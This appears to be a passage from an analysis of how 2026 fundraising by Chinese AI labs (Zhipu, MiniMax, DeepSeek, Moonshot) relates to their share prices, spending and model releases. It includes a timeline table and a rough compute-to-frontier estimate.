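Zhipu's shares were 76% below their peak by 14 September (Yicai Global, *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement*). On 20 October they fell below HK$500 (东方财富网, *港股大模型股持续走低，智谱跌6%，MINIMAX跌7%*, 2026), still more than four times the listing price. MiniMax peaked earlier and had lost more than half its value by 5 June (鞭牛士Bianews, *双双大跌！智谱市值跌破6000亿港元、MiniMax跌破2000亿港元*, 2026). Both companies' shares fell again, by about 7%, on the morning of 23 November (钛媒体, *港股人工智能股多数走弱，MINIMAX跌超7%*).

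Zhipu could still raise money after its share price fell, but it had to give up a larger stake for each dollar. In July it sold about 4.3% of the company for $4.0 billion. In September it sold 4.5% for $2.0 billion, and those shares would have brought in only $1.4 billion at October's price of HK$500.

Zhipu's bonds, worth about $3 billion and due in September 2027, could turn this into a cash problem. The shares would have to rise almost 80% from HK$500 before it made sense to exchange the bonds for them. If they don't, most holders will presumably want cash, and Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was only about $100 million. It would probably have to use money set aside for research or find new investors, quite possibly in a weak market.

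DeepSeek closed its much larger round while AI shares were falling. Investors had discussed a pre-money valuation of about $71 billion in July, and the October valuation was slightly higher. Perhaps companies and state institutions with strategic reasons to invest cared less about share prices. But negotiations had started before most of the decline, so it is hard to say whether DeepSeek could have got the same terms had it started them in October.

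### Why the labs wanted more money

DeepSeek wanted the money to pay for computing, develop models, and hire and keep staff, according to 金融界's *新股消息* (2026). ByteDance, Xiaomi and other competitors had hired away some of its researchers. In September, when DeepSeek had only about 300 people, it announced plans to recruit 150 more. It also planned a data centre campus of a gigawatt or more and was developing its own chip to run its models for users. A campus of that size takes years to build and equip, so it can't have affected the models DeepSeek released in 2026.

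Some of this spending would help DeepSeek more than it would help Chinese AI as a whole. If DeepSeek uses its new money to keep a researcher who would otherwise join ByteDance, ByteDance has to do without that researcher. Similarly, when the supply of chips is fixed, other labs can't buy the chips that DeepSeek buys.

Zhipu said its spending had risen faster than it expected. It had nearly run out of computing power after launching GLM-5 in February and had to suspend sales of its main product, a subscription for programmers. By mid-September it had spent all the money from its listing and almost 35% of the money it raised in July. The spending from the July money alone came to about $1.4 billion in roughly two months, more than four times its research spending in the first half of the year. The comparison is loose, because some of the money must have gone on serving customers or on advance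 payments for computing power.

Zhipu evidently found computing power to buy once it had the money. Its managers told investors that computing was no longer a major limit on short-term revenue growth, and they raised their forecast for annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026 from $2.4 billion to $3 billion (Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast*). They had a strong incentive to sound confident after selling so many shares, and weaker chips are better suited to serving customers than to training a model. But this is some of the best evidence that a shortage of money as well as chips had been holding Zhipu back.

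### Which models came after the money

Money can't improve a model immediately. A lab has to obtain chips, do the main stage of training, and then complete the later stages and testing:

earliest release ≈ date of the money + wait for chips + main training + later training and tests

If each of the three steps takes two months, the whole process takes six. The two-month figure is a guess, but DeepSeek-V3's main training took almost that long, and buyers of Chinese chips faced waits of several months in mid-2026. On this schedule, DeepSeek's June money could produce a new flagship in December 2026 at the earliest, Zhipu's and Moonshot's July money in January 2027, and DeepSeek's October money in April 2027.

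| Model | Released in 2026 | The lab's latest large funding | Could it have paid for the main training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | February | listing, five weeks earlier | almost certainly not |
| DeepSeek V4 | April | no outside investors yet | no |
| MiniMax M3 | June | listing, five months earlier | possibly |
| Kimi K3 | July | May round, about two months earlier | a small part at most |
| GLM-5.3 | August | July share sale, about a month earlier | no, an update of GLM-5 |
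| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September | June round, three months earlier | possibly |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | July round, under three months earlier | no, an update of K3 |

The large rounds therefore contributed little or nothing to V4 and K3, the strongest models on the list. Moonshot launched K3 while its summer round was still open, as Jiang (2026) reported six days later in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*. The cash Moonshot held the previous December would have covered about four years' rent for the Alibaba cluster on which it trained K3, at an estimated $350 million a year. Moonshot had other costs, but it could afford K3 when investors still valued the company at $4.3 billion.

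A lab that is confident of raising money can also start spending before the round closes. DeepSeek began talking to investors in April, and Moonshot may have rented more chips in the spring because it expected to raise more by the summer. The dates in the table could therefore understate the money's influence.

### Whether the labs sped up

The time between model releases shows no clear change. DeepSeek spent much less time on V4.1-Flash than on V4, but the Flash models are its smaller ones. The main training of V4 Flash would have cost roughly $4 million at V3's speed and rental price, so DeepSeek hardly needed Tencent's money to train another model like it.

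The gaps between major models grew longer at the two listed companies. MiniMax took almost twice as long to replace M2 as to replace M1, although its research spending had more than doubled. Zhipu released GLM-5 less than seven months after its previous major model, but by early December, almost ten months after GLM-5, it had released only updates. A lab may take longer because it is training a bigger model, as Zhipu is with GLM-5.5, so the longer gaps aren't evidence that the money slowed either company down.

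Moonshot comes closest to the expected pattern. K3.1 Pro was about a month closer to the frontier at release than K3 had been. Moonshot's finances had improved greatly in between, and it may well have used some of the new money for the later stages of K3.1 Pro's training. But the gain had disappeared by early December, when better American models were available. Moonshot was also already releasing updates every few months before it had this money.

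Alibaba offers a rough comparison because it pays for Qwen mainly out of profits. Its releases sped up, with Qwen3.8-Max coming five and a half months after Qwen3.5 and Qwen4-Max less than four months after that. So if DeepSeek or Moonshot did speed up, competition or better methods could explain it as easily as the new money could. The comparison is rough because Alibaba also increased its AI spending and sold $10 billion of new shares in August.

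Success also attracted money, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Investors became keener on Moonshot after K3 launched, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). K3 came before most of the money, but yearly totals don't show this order and could suggest that a richer Moonshot had made a better model. K3 can't explain the whole rise in Moonshot's valuation, though, because it had already reached about $30 billion in June. Growing revenue and general enthusiasm for Chinese AI probably explain much of the rise.

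Even a real improvement would be hard to detect this soon. If effective compute at the frontier grows 17-fold a year, a lab that doubles its compute gains only about three months on the frontier. Estimates of V4's lag alone differ by six months, depending on the tests. A fivefold increase in compute would bring a gain of

log 5 / log 17 ≈ 0.57 years

or almost seven months, which should show up in most tests. The labs now have enough money to attempt such an increase, but they may not find enough chips, particularly if they all try at once.

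GLM-5.5 could be the first flagship model whose main training run Zhipu paid for with the large sums investors provided in 2026. But the new American rule on overseas computing will also affect it, so it will be hard to separate how much more money and less certain access to chips each affected its performance.
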